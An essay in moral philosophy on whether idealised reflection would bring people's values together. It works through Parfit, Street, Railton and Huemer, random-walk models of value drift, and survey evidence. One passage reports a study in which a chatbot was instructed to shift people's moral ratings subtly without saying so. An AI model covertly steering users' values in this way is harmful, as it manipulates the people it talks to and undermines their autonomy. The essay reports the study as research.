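Someone might be fully informed and perfectly consistent and still want something terrible. In "Morality as Consistency in Living", Gibbard (1999) imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the facts, including how his victims feel, and none of his desires conflict.

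Hubin describes a similar character and explains why reflection wouldn't reform him. Suppose two people care about their friends but not about strangers. They try to make their desires more systematic, can't find a relevant difference between friends and strangers, and end up caring about everyone. This works because they already care about someone. If Caligula made his desires more systematic, he would presumably just want suffering more consistently.

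Sharon Street (2009), in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", discusses a group of such "ideally coherent eccentrics". The title refers to Parfit's example of a man who would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks this is plainly irrational. Street argues that if we imagine in detail a being who has these values and lives by them consistently, he seems very strange, but we can't point to a mistake he is making.

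Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, defends Parfit's view that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever we happen to want now. We might criticise a man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays for drawing an arbitrary line, since Tuesday's pain feels just like Wednesday's. But if consistency were all that mattered, he could fix the problem by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day, which would be worse.

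Chappell also discusses Sobel's reply that subjectivists could accept a principle on which our later reasons give us reasons now. On this principle, the man has a reason now to prevent the agony because he will want it to stop when it comes. Chappell objects that a future desire for agony, or for counting blades of grass, would then count just as much.

Suppose Parfit is right and the eccentrics are making a mistake. It doesn't follow that they would discover it. Caligula already has all the nonmoral facts and a consistent set of desires, so a realist who expects him to converge has to say what else would move him. (Some think that experience would, because anyone who felt certain states would see that they were good.)

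Bernard Williams gives a general reason to doubt that anything must lead different people to the same values when they reflect. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), he holds that reason can motivate someone only by connecting with a motivation they already have. One of his examples is a man who treats his wife badly and cares about nothing that would lead him to stop. We can call him brutal or selfish, but Williams thinks he has no reason to be nicer.

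If Williams is right, where you end up depends on what you cared about at the start. Christine Korsgaard (1986) replied that this may not matter, because if pure reason can motivate people, every rational being already has the motivation Williams requires. Smith (1994) accepted most of Williams's account of deliberation but still expected convergence. So Williams doesn't show that rational people would diverge, but anyone who expects convergence still has to find a motivation that all rational people share.

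Caligula is a bigger problem for Smith than for someone who only wants to know whether humans would agree. Hubin allows that there may be no humans who want suffering for its own sake, or that any who do may have other desires that reflection could work on. He describes such convergence as a lucky fact about human nature. Smith can't rely on luck, because he wants reason alone to produce the agreement, but Ruth would be satisfied even if Omar came to agree with her only because they are both human. However, Forethought's worry that shared human preferences are too vague applies here, and Hubin is also very pessimistic about convergence among actual humans.

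### Parfit's mountain

Parfit thought that people under ideal conditions would mostly agree about what matters. In *On What Matters* (2011) these conditions include knowing the relevant facts, understanding the arguments, using the same concepts and being free from distorting influences such as self-interest. His reasoning is roughly:

1. There are truths about what matters, which people can recognise by thinking carefully.
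2. Under ideal conditions, nothing would stop them from recognising these truths.
3. So under ideal conditions they would have similar beliefs about what matters.

Parfit saw that the argument also works in reverse. If careful people would still disagree deeply under ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that we can recognise such truths. Moral philosophers, who are at least fairly careful, seem to disagree about the nature of morality, so Parfit spends much of the book trying to show that three rival theories agree. Kantians ask which principles we could will everybody to follow, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if people generally accepted them.

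In Chappell's account, Parfit begins with a Kantian test, under which an act is wrong unless we could rationally will that everyone believe such acts are permitted. But if murder were the only way to save my life, I might rationally will that everyone believe such murders are permitted. So Parfit asks instead what *everyone* could rationally will, which makes the test contractualist. He then argues that everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best, since we always have good enough reasons to choose what is impartially best, even when it is much worse for us. He also argues that no other principles would be acceptable to everyone. If he is right, supporters of the three theories have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides", since all three theories recommend the same principles.

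The argument depends heavily on what people could rationally choose. Parfit thinks a father could rationally choose principles that would require him to sacrifice his child to save five strangers, because these principles would apply to everyone throughout history, and the millions of lives they saved would outweigh his child's. Chappell finds it odd that what you may do to your own child should depend on how many people will live in the future.

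Contractualists may also not have to give up the idea that we shouldn't injure one person as a means of helping another. Parfit argues that if we could save a life only by destroying somebody else's leg, contractualists would have to allow it. He says they can't object that the injury would be wrong, because their theory is supposed to tell us what is wrong. If they only compare the losses, a life outweighs a leg. Michael Otsuka replies that we may sense the injury is wrong because we're noticing something that counts against it in its own right.

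Even if Parfit succeeds in showing that three moral theories agree, people might still disagree. As Chappell notes, act consequentialism and virtue ethics seem to fall outside this agreement, and most people have never held any of these theories. Parfit also revised the theories he argues agree, and a Kantian may prefer the original version.

Another problem is that Ruth and Omar could both accept all of Parfit's combined theory and still disagree about the future. Under the theory, we should follow the principles that would make things go best, but we need some other view of what "best" is. Ruth would think the best principles are those that fill the galaxy with happiness machines, while Omar would think they are those that prevent it.

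Realists may not need convergence as much as Parfit feared. Chappell thinks that meeting someone who reasons well from different starting points isn't by itself evidence that you have reasoned badly. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, points out that realism is only the view that there are *some* objective moral truths, so a realist can accept that other moral questions have no objective answer. These are good defences of realism, but they make it a weaker reason to expect agreement.

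### Could social pressure do the work?

All of these arguments rely on people thinking well. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes a process that doesn't. Railton thinks that what is morally right is, roughly, what we would approve of if we were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. He also thinks that societies are under some pressure to move in that direction:

1. If a society's norms neglect some group's interests, that group will tend to be discontented.
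2. Discontent causes unrest, poor morale and resistance, which put pressure on the society to take more account of the group.
3. So over time, norms tend to move towards serving everyone's interests.

For example, a landlord who takes too much of the harvest may find that his tenants work slowly, hide grain and eventually burn down his barn. He may start treating them better without thinking about morality at all. Railton claims only that this tends to happen, and he recognises that repression or ideology can prevent it.

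The process depends on a rough balance of power, since the neglected group has to be able to cause trouble. If machines could bring in the harvest and guard the barn, the landlord could ignore his tenants indefinitely. Some groups have no power to begin with. Forethought notes that humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or go on strike. It may also become possible to design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. That might still be bad, but nobody would feel pressure to treat them differently.

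Even where power is balanced, the process changes rules more than it changes people's values. The landlord may give his tenants rights and still wish he didn't have to. Railton himself doesn't think a rational person always has a reason to do what is right. So social pressure might lead Ruth and Omar to a rule that gives each of them half the galaxy, and each could still think the other's half was wasted.

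### Which arguments need moral realism?

The argument from error doesn't depend on moral truths, because people can correct their factual beliefs whether or not such truths exist. Railton calls himself a realist, but discontented tenants would still burn barns if realism were false. Smith's 1994 prediction that people would come to agree does depend on moral truths, since he uses them to explain the agreement, although he understands them in terms of what rational people would want. Parfit relies on realism most heavily, because he needs moral truths that are independent of what anyone wants and that people can recognise.

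Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) argues against this strong kind of realism. Evolution has influenced what we value, and realists have to say whether it led us towards the moral truth. If it didn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near right, and thinking harder about badly mistaken values may not help much. If it did, realists have to explain how knowing the moral truth helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks it is simpler to say that people who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not caring for children was objectively good. If so, the fact that nearly everyone thinks parents should look after their children is poor evidence of a shared ability to recognise moral truths.

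Moral realists often reply that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which let us discover mathematical truths that were no use to our ancestors and may let us discover moral truths too. This might be right, but mathematicians can usually settle a dispute with a proof, and moral philosophers who disagree, such as Singer and Scanlon, have no comparable method.

A subjectivist can accept all of Street's argument and still expect humans to agree because they share an evolutionary history. Such a subjectivist should be most confident of agreement on matters that were important to our ancestors' survival, such as children, pain and returning favours, and much less confident of agreement on happiness machines.

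## Why might reflection drive people further apart?

Ruth and Omar agree about almost everything that a government or a charity might do for a poor family this year. Forethought argues that such agreement doesn't show that people have nearly the same values, or that reflection would only have to settle some details, because much of what people now agree on is useful for nearly any purpose. Health and money are useful both to a hedonist and to a monk who disapproves of pleasure, and two people can both want a malaria vaccine without having any final aim in common. Some people may also profess common moral views only out of prudence, because others might shun them or refuse to do business with them if they professed very unusual ones.

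### When the easy improvements run out

Suppose Ruth's friend Mei thinks a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Ruth and Mei know an elderly woman, Ana, who has arthritis and is writing a history of her village. They both want to cure the arthritis, Ruth because it hurts and Mei because Ana wants to type.

With much better technology, Ruth and Mei would change Ana's life in different ways. Writing the history frustrates Ana most mornings, so Ruth would remove the frustration, then raise Ana's mood directly, and eventually replace the history with something more pleasant. Mei would leave the frustration and give Ana access to every archive in the country and another fifty years to finish. By the end, Ruth's version of Ana is continuously blissful and hardly wants anything, so Mei finds little to value in her life. Mei's version is a great historian with ordinary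 moods, which Ruth considers a waste of the technology.

Forethought imagines two moral views that each rank improvements to the world by priority. Both put curing the easily curable diseases near the top, followed by ending extreme poverty. The rankings may match for a very long way, but eventually they could diverge so much that achieving a near-best future on one view rules out achieving one on the other. Forethought expects this kind of divergence between lives optimised for pleasure and lives optimised for satisfied preferences.

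Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) describes a statistical pattern behind this divergence. People with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander compares moral theories to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both oppose stealing from the poor, and he thinks they agree because they fitted their theories to the same ordinary cases.

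The pattern by itself may do little harm. If Ruth and Omar each score a million possible futures, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, Ruth's favourite future will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her scale and about 4.4 on Omar's. Omar's own favourite will be about 4.9 above average on his scale, so if Ruth's favourite came about instead, he would lose only about a tenth of what he could have gained over an average future.

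Omar loses nearly everything only if the correlation itself fails. Carlsmith's "An even deeper atheism" (2024) discusses an argument that it could, known as "extremal Goodhart" after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about familiar options, but that agreement may disappear in the far larger space that a very powerful optimiser searches. Ruth's favourite future would then be no better, by Omar's values, than a random arrangement of matter.

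A near miss could also lose much of the possible value if the best options are far better than the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely, and that the vast majority of experiences would yield less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones.

Carlsmith doesn't think the Goodhart argument is conclusive, since its supporters have to explain when and why the correlation fails. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online reply to such arguments, adds that some correlations hold at the extremes. Even if the argument is right, strong optimisation only makes people's existing differences matter more, and whether reflection would also create new ones is a separate question.

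### A random walk through moral views

People's present agreement is weak evidence of where they would end up after far more reflection than anyone has done so far. Forethought explains this by comparing reflection to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

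The essay also models reflection as at least partly a random walk. In this model, a person's moral view is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one of which might be how much weight she gives to pleasure. Ruth and Omar both start at the origin, an assumption that favours convergence, since in fact they already disagree. Each then takes many small random steps, independently of the other.

Choose the units so that after *t* years each person's position has variance *t* in every dimension. The variance of the difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the difference between Ruth's position and Omar's has variance *t* + *t* = 2*t* in every dimension. Taking the root-mean-square distance as the typical one:

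- The typical distance of each person from the origin is √(*dt*).
- The typical gap between them is √(2*dt*).

The gap therefore grows with the square root of time and is always √2 times either person's distance from the origin. In two dimensions, the gap is 2 after one year, 20 after a hundred years and about 63 after a thousand. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary objected that the choice of two dimensions was unmotivated. Moorhouse agreed that it was arbitrary but said the result generalises, with people diverging faster in higher dimensions.

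A random walk would drive people's values apart more slowly than the comparison with walkers suggests. If two people walk in straight lines in different directions, the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance they cover, so it is about 16,000 times as wide after 100 miles as after ten metres. Over the same increase in time, the gap between two random walkers grows only about 127-fold.

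Ruth and Omar's steps might not be independent either, because they could read the same books and find the same arguments persuasive. If the correlation between their steps is *ρ*, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − *ρ*)*t*. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap is about a third as large as before, but it still grows without limit.

### Adding a pull

People who expect convergence will say that the model leaves out the purpose of reflection, which is to get closer to something. The model can include this, as in the following illustration, which uses invented numbers and isn't part of Forethought's argument.

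Suppose that, as well as taking random steps, each person moves back towards a fixed point *m*, covering a fraction *k* of the remaining distance each year. In one dimension, a view *X* then changes over a short time d*t* by

d*X* = −*k*(*X* − *m*) d*t* + d*W*,

where d*W* is a random step with variance d*t*. The further someone strays from *m*, the harder the pull. The variance of each person's position now levels off at 1/(2*k*), so the variance of the difference between two people levels off at 1/*k* in each dimension. If *k* is 0.02 and there are two dimensions, the typical gap rises to 10 and stays there. Without the pull it would reach 200 after ten thousand years.

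If Ruth's and Omar's fixed points are 40 units apart, the typical gap between them settles at about 41 instead. More reflection will never close it, because reflection leads each of them towards a different fixed point.

Even if Ruth and Omar share a fixed point, the bounded gap between them may be too wide. If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, the gap might need to shrink from 10 to 1, which would take a pull a hundred times as strong.

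A general trend in moral opinion isn't enough to keep Ruth and Omar together. The same reader compared humanity's morality to an oil tanker that a slow, steady tug can turn, since a few people who seek the good might gradually influence everyone else. A steady push eventually outweighs random drift, because its effect grows in proportion to time and the drift grows only with the square root of time. But if the push moves Ruth and Omar equally far each year, the gap between them grows as it would have without it. Moorhouse also worried that bad views might spread more easily than good ones.

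The dispute is then about whether reflection pulls people towards particular values, and whether it pulls everyone towards the same ones. It would do so if there were a moral truth that people could recognise, or if people shared a standard that they currently apply badly. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral reasoning as a computation with limited resources, points out that people with the same values can disagree because one considers more beings while another traces consequences further. If that is why Ruth and Omar disagree, more time to think should bring them together. If they have different standards, more time may only help each of them apply their own.

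### Two utilitarians and a galaxy

Suppose Omar gives up his pluralism and becomes a classical utilitarian, so he and Ruth both want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide what to build. Forethought lists several things they would need to agree on, including what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce them most efficiently.

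Ruth might think the best experience resembles being absorbed in music, while Omar thinks it resembles falling in love. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians splitting in this way over "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", two slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure. If value drops quickly with distance from the optimum, each group could regard a galaxy filled with the other's hedonium as nearly worthless.

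This is an example of a free parameter, a question about value that facts and consistency leave open. Measuring which experience is more pleasant doesn't settle it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Parfit's observation that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Measuring how strongly an experience attracts people doesn't settle it either, because addicts can crave drugs without valuing the experience, and many people value sad films and exhausting exercise. Ruth and Omar could agree to use attraction as their measure anyway, but that would be a further choice about value.

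Some of the questions on Forethought's list look less free than others. Once Ruth and Omar agree on which experience they want, they may face an ordinary factual question about which machine produces it with the fewest resources, and a thousand years of science might answer that.

People who aren't classical utilitarians have more questions to settle. They need a theory of welfare and a way of trading different goods against one another. They also have to decide whether nature or beauty has value apart from anyone's welfare, and whether it is good to create new happy people. Even the exact function relating the number of happy lives to their value matters. Suppose Ruth values *n* happy lives at *n* and Omar values them at √*n*, and they can have either a million happy lives for certain or a 50% chance of three million and otherwise none. Both know the odds and neither is inconsistent, but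 Ruth takes the gamble, because its expected value to her is 1.5 million. Omar takes the certain million, because he values it at 1,000 and the gamble at only about 866.

Small chances of disagreement add up. If twenty such questions mattered, and two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each one independently, they would agree on all twenty only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). This estimate could be much too pessimistic, because people's answers are probably linked and some of the questions may hardly matter. But a single disagreement can be enough to drive people far apart. Carlsmith mentions classical and negative utilitarians, who tend to have similar thinking styles and even share blogging communities. At the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians want an empty one.

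### What anti-realism adds

A realist can hope that each of these questions has a right answer, but an anti-realist can appeal only to facts, consistency and people's own attitudes to settle them. So two people with different attitudes may answer differently without either being mistaken. They would probably also choose different procedures for reflecting, which could drive their answers further apart. Forethought concludes that a subjectivist shouldn't expect society to converge on a view that she would endorse.

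Carlsmith quotes a similar argument that Yudkowsky makes about AI. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which give a mind reason to correct it. Unusual goals don't prompt any comparable correction, so Yudkowsky expects "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning different sets of values that would each survive reflection. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans. We too have conflicting motives, and how we resolve them depends on details of where we started.

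This is a strong reply to anti-realists who assume that reflection makes people's values converge. But it doesn't show that their values would diverge, because something other than moral truth might make them converge.

People's care for each other may limit how far their values diverge. A comment on Carlsmith's essay, in the thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, suggests that part of what I want may be for you to get what you want, in which case our values can't diverge completely. Suppose Ruth gives half the weight to her own tastes and half to whatever Omar wants all things considered, and Omar does the same for her. If *r* and *o* stand for how well an outcome satisfies their separate tastes, Ruth values it at (2*r* + *o*)/3 and Omar at (*r* + 2*o*)/3. Their valuations differ by a third as much as *r* and *o* do.

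Some readers of Forethought's essay expected to care about other people in this way after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is a reason to expect convergence even without realism. But they doubt that the concern would last, because so much reflection would make everyone involved extraordinarily different from who they are now. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

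### Changing the people who reflect

So far Ruth and Omar have changed their views without altering their brains. With advanced technology, some people might stay basically human, others might enhance their bodies, and others might upload themselves and then take many different forms. If people converge because they share human nature, those who have replaced theirs may stop converging. Small early differences could also lead people to modify themselves in different ways, which would then change how they reflect.

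People might also consult different AI advisers, which Forethought expects to vary in their training and personalities. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) presents CHAL, a system in which AI agents debate a question. Users choose an ethical system, a system of reasoning and a standard for knowledge in advance, because different settings can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence.

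An adviser can also influence a person without stating a conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to shift people's moral ratings of events in a set direction without telling them outright to raise or lower a rating. The chatbot asked for their reasons, offered a few considerations and invited a minor adjustment. If brief conversations can have lasting effects, a thousand years with a subtly biased adviser could change a person's values greatly. The bias could equally make people agree, if they all used the same adviser.

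Different advisers might also come to agree. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had language models debate who was to blame in everyday dilemmas, and tracked which of 48 values they appealed to. The models favoured different values, but those that reached a consensus on blame also became more alike in the values they invoked. This is some evidence that debate can offset differences in training, though it is much easier to agree about everyday dilemmas than about how to use a galaxy's resources.

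### Could humans converge when nobody else does?

Forethought finds it the least plausible of its three scenarios that humans would converge with one another while AIs and aliens would not, although this is a common hope. It argues that shared human preferences are too vague, and that anything more precise should also work on other minds. Free parameters show how vague those preferences are. Expecting them to select a single kind of best experience is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of "an astronomical haystack".

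Carlsmith raises a similar challenge for people who fear that AIs with slightly wrong values could create a worthless future. If slight differences in values are that dangerous, these people need to explain why the differences between humans are safe. Humans are more like one another than like AIs, but Carlsmith asks how alike they would need to be to avoid this danger.

Forethought's argument is weaker if arguments can change values only by building on motives that humans already have. In Hubin's example, two people who cared about their friends came to care about strangers when they couldn't find a relevant difference between friends and strangers. An AI that cared about nobody could follow the same reasoning and remain unmoved. So humans might converge without the AI, because they have both good arguments and sympathy, and neither would be enough alone. It's less clear how sympathy could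 help anyone choose between hedonium-1 and hedonium-2.

The best case for human convergence starts from biology. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that complex psychological adaptations must be typical of the whole species, even though every person is genetically unique. Such an adaptation depends on many genes, which sexual reproduction reshuffles in each generation. If an adaptation needed twenty genes and each occurred independently in only half the population, about one person in a million would have all twenty.

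Yudkowsky uses this argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), with one general exception for sex differences. LessWrong's entry *human universal* illustrates the idea with birds, which all have wings, though some have slightly smoother feathers. Similarly, people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise.

Yudkowsky extends the point to morality in a passage quoted in the thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. He thinks that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people. Readers disagree about how much convergence Yudkowsky expects. One takes him to mean that human reflection would end in a relatively small part of the space of possible goals.

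People's values could easily be close together compared with all possible goals, which include maximising paperclips, and people could still disagree about the best use of a galaxy. The biological argument supports the claim that people share the same basic motivations, but the strength of each motivation can still vary from person to person. Ruth and Omar both enjoy pleasure and value their friends, but they disagree about the happiness machines because they weigh these things differently. Steven Byrnes traces what people value to innate drives such as hunger in *Valence & Normativity* (2023), but he guesses that humans are not similar enough to reach the same morality.

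A better reply from defenders is that passengers can get off Alexander's trains. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people's moral theories mostly rationalise intuitions they share. Someone with enormous power might see where her theory was leading, dislike it, and revise the theory. Ruth might visit the first planet of happiness machines and find it horrible. But she might also love it, and human intuitions developed in circumstances nothing like these.

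*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that people's selfish preferences are mostly about their own lives, not distant galaxies, so both sides may be able to get what they want in many conflicts. It also argues that people have already converged a good deal on morality, although modern life is extreme by our ancestors' standards. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) also claims that people from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions if they have the same evidence and ways of reasoning. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do much better with the future than a paperclip maximiser. But he calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

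## What happens when real people and societies reflect?

If convergence is an empirical hypothesis, as Carlsmith says, we should look for evidence. But nobody has reflected under ideal conditions. Even in long experiments, people deliberate for only a few days, care what the other participants think of them, and still hold many of their factual errors at the end. Societies have had centuries to reflect, but their values also change because of wars, wages and television.

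So the evidence can't show where Ruth and Omar would be after a thousand years, but it can test some assumptions behind predictions about them. Someone who thinks that people disagree mainly because they lack information should expect them to disagree less when they have more of it. If they don't, she can reply that they still didn't have enough, so the result is only weak evidence against her view. Finding less disagreement wouldn't support her view much either, because people might come to agree about refugees for reasons that don't apply to questions about a galaxy.

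A whole group's views can shift without its members coming to agree. Convergence requires the spread of views around the average to shrink, but much of the evidence people offer for convergence is only about the average.

### Have the world's values been converging?

The World Values Survey has asked representative samples of adults about religion, family, politics and tolerance since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) uses a method from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel to place countries on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, traditional societies emphasise family ties, deference to authority and absolute moral standards, and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The second dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values,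 such as tolerance and having a say in decisions.

Forethought notes that societies generally shift towards secular-rational and self-expression values as they industrialise and then move into knowledge work. If every country is going through this shift and most are getting richer, their values should end up roughly the same.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) tested this prediction in "Worldwide divergence of values". They used survey answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, on 40 questions asked in every round between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how far apart the countries' average answers were. The spread grew for 27 of the 40. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. The increase was 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is important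 in a child.

Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Other countries moved the same way at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada over about twenty years, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places roughly doubled their income per person from similar starting points, but the gap in acceptance between them grew by half. So Inglehart and Welzel could be right about the direction of change even if values diverge.

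A defender of convergence could argue that Hong Kong is following the same path as other societies, only later. Suppose two countries follow the same path thirty years apart, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The gap between them will widen while the first is changing quickly, and close as the second catches up. The divergence does seem to have slowed. In 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

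Pakistan, though, moved the other way on obedience. Average support for the most divisive freedoms has also been stable across Asia and Africa. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, which looks more like convergence within regions than global convergence.

The survey is limited as evidence about reflection. A different set of 40 questions might give a different answer. Interviewers also talk to new people in each round, so we can't tell whether anyone thought hard and changed their mind or younger people just replaced older ones.

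Citizens have come to agree more with each other in some countries and less in others, with no general trend. In the United States, groups of politically like-minded people moved further apart on the issues between 1988 and 2024, mostly from 2008 to 2020.

### Is liberalisation evidence of moral truth?

Convergence looks more plausible over a longer period. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that long-run convergence towards liberalism supports moral realism. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion.

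Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if unrelated causes had pushed so many issues in the same direction in so many places.

His explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are gradually finding this out. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. They tend to argue well and to have influential jobs, so their society becomes a little more liberal, and the next reformers start from there. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had got used to Locke's kind of toleration, they could more easily see that atheists deserved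 it too.

Huemer explains the end of slavery like this:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people were likely to come to see it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they see as seriously unjust.
5. So people were likely to abolish slavery.

Most of Huemer's critics would accept that slavery is unjust in some sense, but they doubt step 1 and offer explanations of the trend that don't rely on it.

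One explanation is economic. People had argued against slavery for centuries before the abolitionists won, and by then wage labour had become a workable alternative, which seems to have mattered a great deal. Huemer replies that industrialisation doesn't obviously explain votes for women or the decline of torture. He also doubts that comfort makes people liberal, because aristocrats were comfortable and did much of the oppressing.

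The economist Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* suggests an answer to the point about aristocrats. A society's wealth can affect people in ways that their own wealth doesn't. Rich societies have much lower fertility, for example, even when their rich and poor members have about the same number of children. Liberal values might likewise come from living in a rich society, which medieval aristocrats didn't. Moral opinions have changed over thousands of years, but Hanson also thinks it isn't obvious that they vary less now, as they would if they had converged.

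Pressure to conform makes the coincidence smaller than Huemer suggests. Campaigners against slavery, segregation and the exclusion of women borrowed one another's arguments, and governments pressured other governments, as Britain did to get many countries to give up the slave trade. Forethought also describes how the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 the Church's president had a revelation that the practice should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Hassan adds that when one group occupies another's land, people who dissent from the new norms can lose the resources that sustained their old views.

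Modern values may also depend on how history happened to go. Forethought suggests that they might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The global trend that philosophers now try to explain might then have been one towards deference.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, tries to explain the whole trend with a single account. He thinks early human bands lived under violent alpha males until hunter-gatherers overthrew them and enforced equality, at least among men. Agriculture brought hierarchy back. Like Railton's tenants, people at the bottom of a hierarchy push for better treatment whenever they get the chance, although armies and police slow their progress. As societies become safer and richer, their members also find it easier to empathise with outsiders.

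Huemer has a good reply to many debunking explanations: liberal values run against our obvious biases. Evolution and culture would lead us to favour our own group, which is contrary to liberalism. But on Cofnas's account, self-interest leads anybody who isn't on top to favour equality, and empathy can explain the rest. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer also explains moral progress by cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it.

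Cofnas thinks realists and anti-realists can both predict a trend towards liberalism, so the trend by itself supports neither view. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, thought humans might well converge in ethics. But he denied that this would be like convergence in science, where the best explanation may be that scientists have found out how things are.

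It is also unclear whether the trend is progress. People today got their values from the process they are assessing, so they would probably have approved of wherever it led. Forethought suggests looking at the last two centuries as a total utilitarian would, for whom a world with more happy people is better. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have over a billion people. On this view, the move to small families may have been an enormous loss. Factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, now account for more than 70 billion land animals a year. Few people consider either change when they judge the moral record of the modern world.

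Even if Huemer is right, liberalism in his sense is a very broad outlook that Ruth and Omar already share. It rules out forcing anyone into a happiness machine, but it doesn't settle whether a galaxy full of people who chose to enter one would be wonderful or a waste.

### Do people who study ethics agree more?

Professional philosophers have done more moral reflection than most people, have read many of the same books and have had decades to persuade each other, but they still disagree about ethics. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 7,685 of them about their views for "Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey" (2023), and 1,785 replied. On normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. On metaethics, 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism.

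Philosophers agree much more about some cases. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. About 77% of the philosophers who answered said they wouldn't enter it, and 13% said they would. This might encourage Omar, since it suggests that most of them care about more than how life feels. But they were thinking about their own lives as they are now, and a person could refuse the tank and still want distant galaxies full of bliss. We also don't know how far studying philosophy produced these answers, because people with certain intuitions may be more likely to become philosophers.

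Philosophers' judgements can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. For "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. In one scenario, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. In another, you can save them by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Similarly, the imaginary Omar became a hedonist or a pluralist depending on which argument he heard first.

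In "Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection", Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried making people reflect. They imposed a delay and encouraged participants to consider other versions and descriptions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues did no better. In "Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments", Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. The ethicists did slightly better in some cases.

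The results count against the idea that a bit more training and thought reliably remove these effects. But a philosopher answering an online questionnaire isn't doing her best work, and she might correct for the order if she spent a month on the problem.

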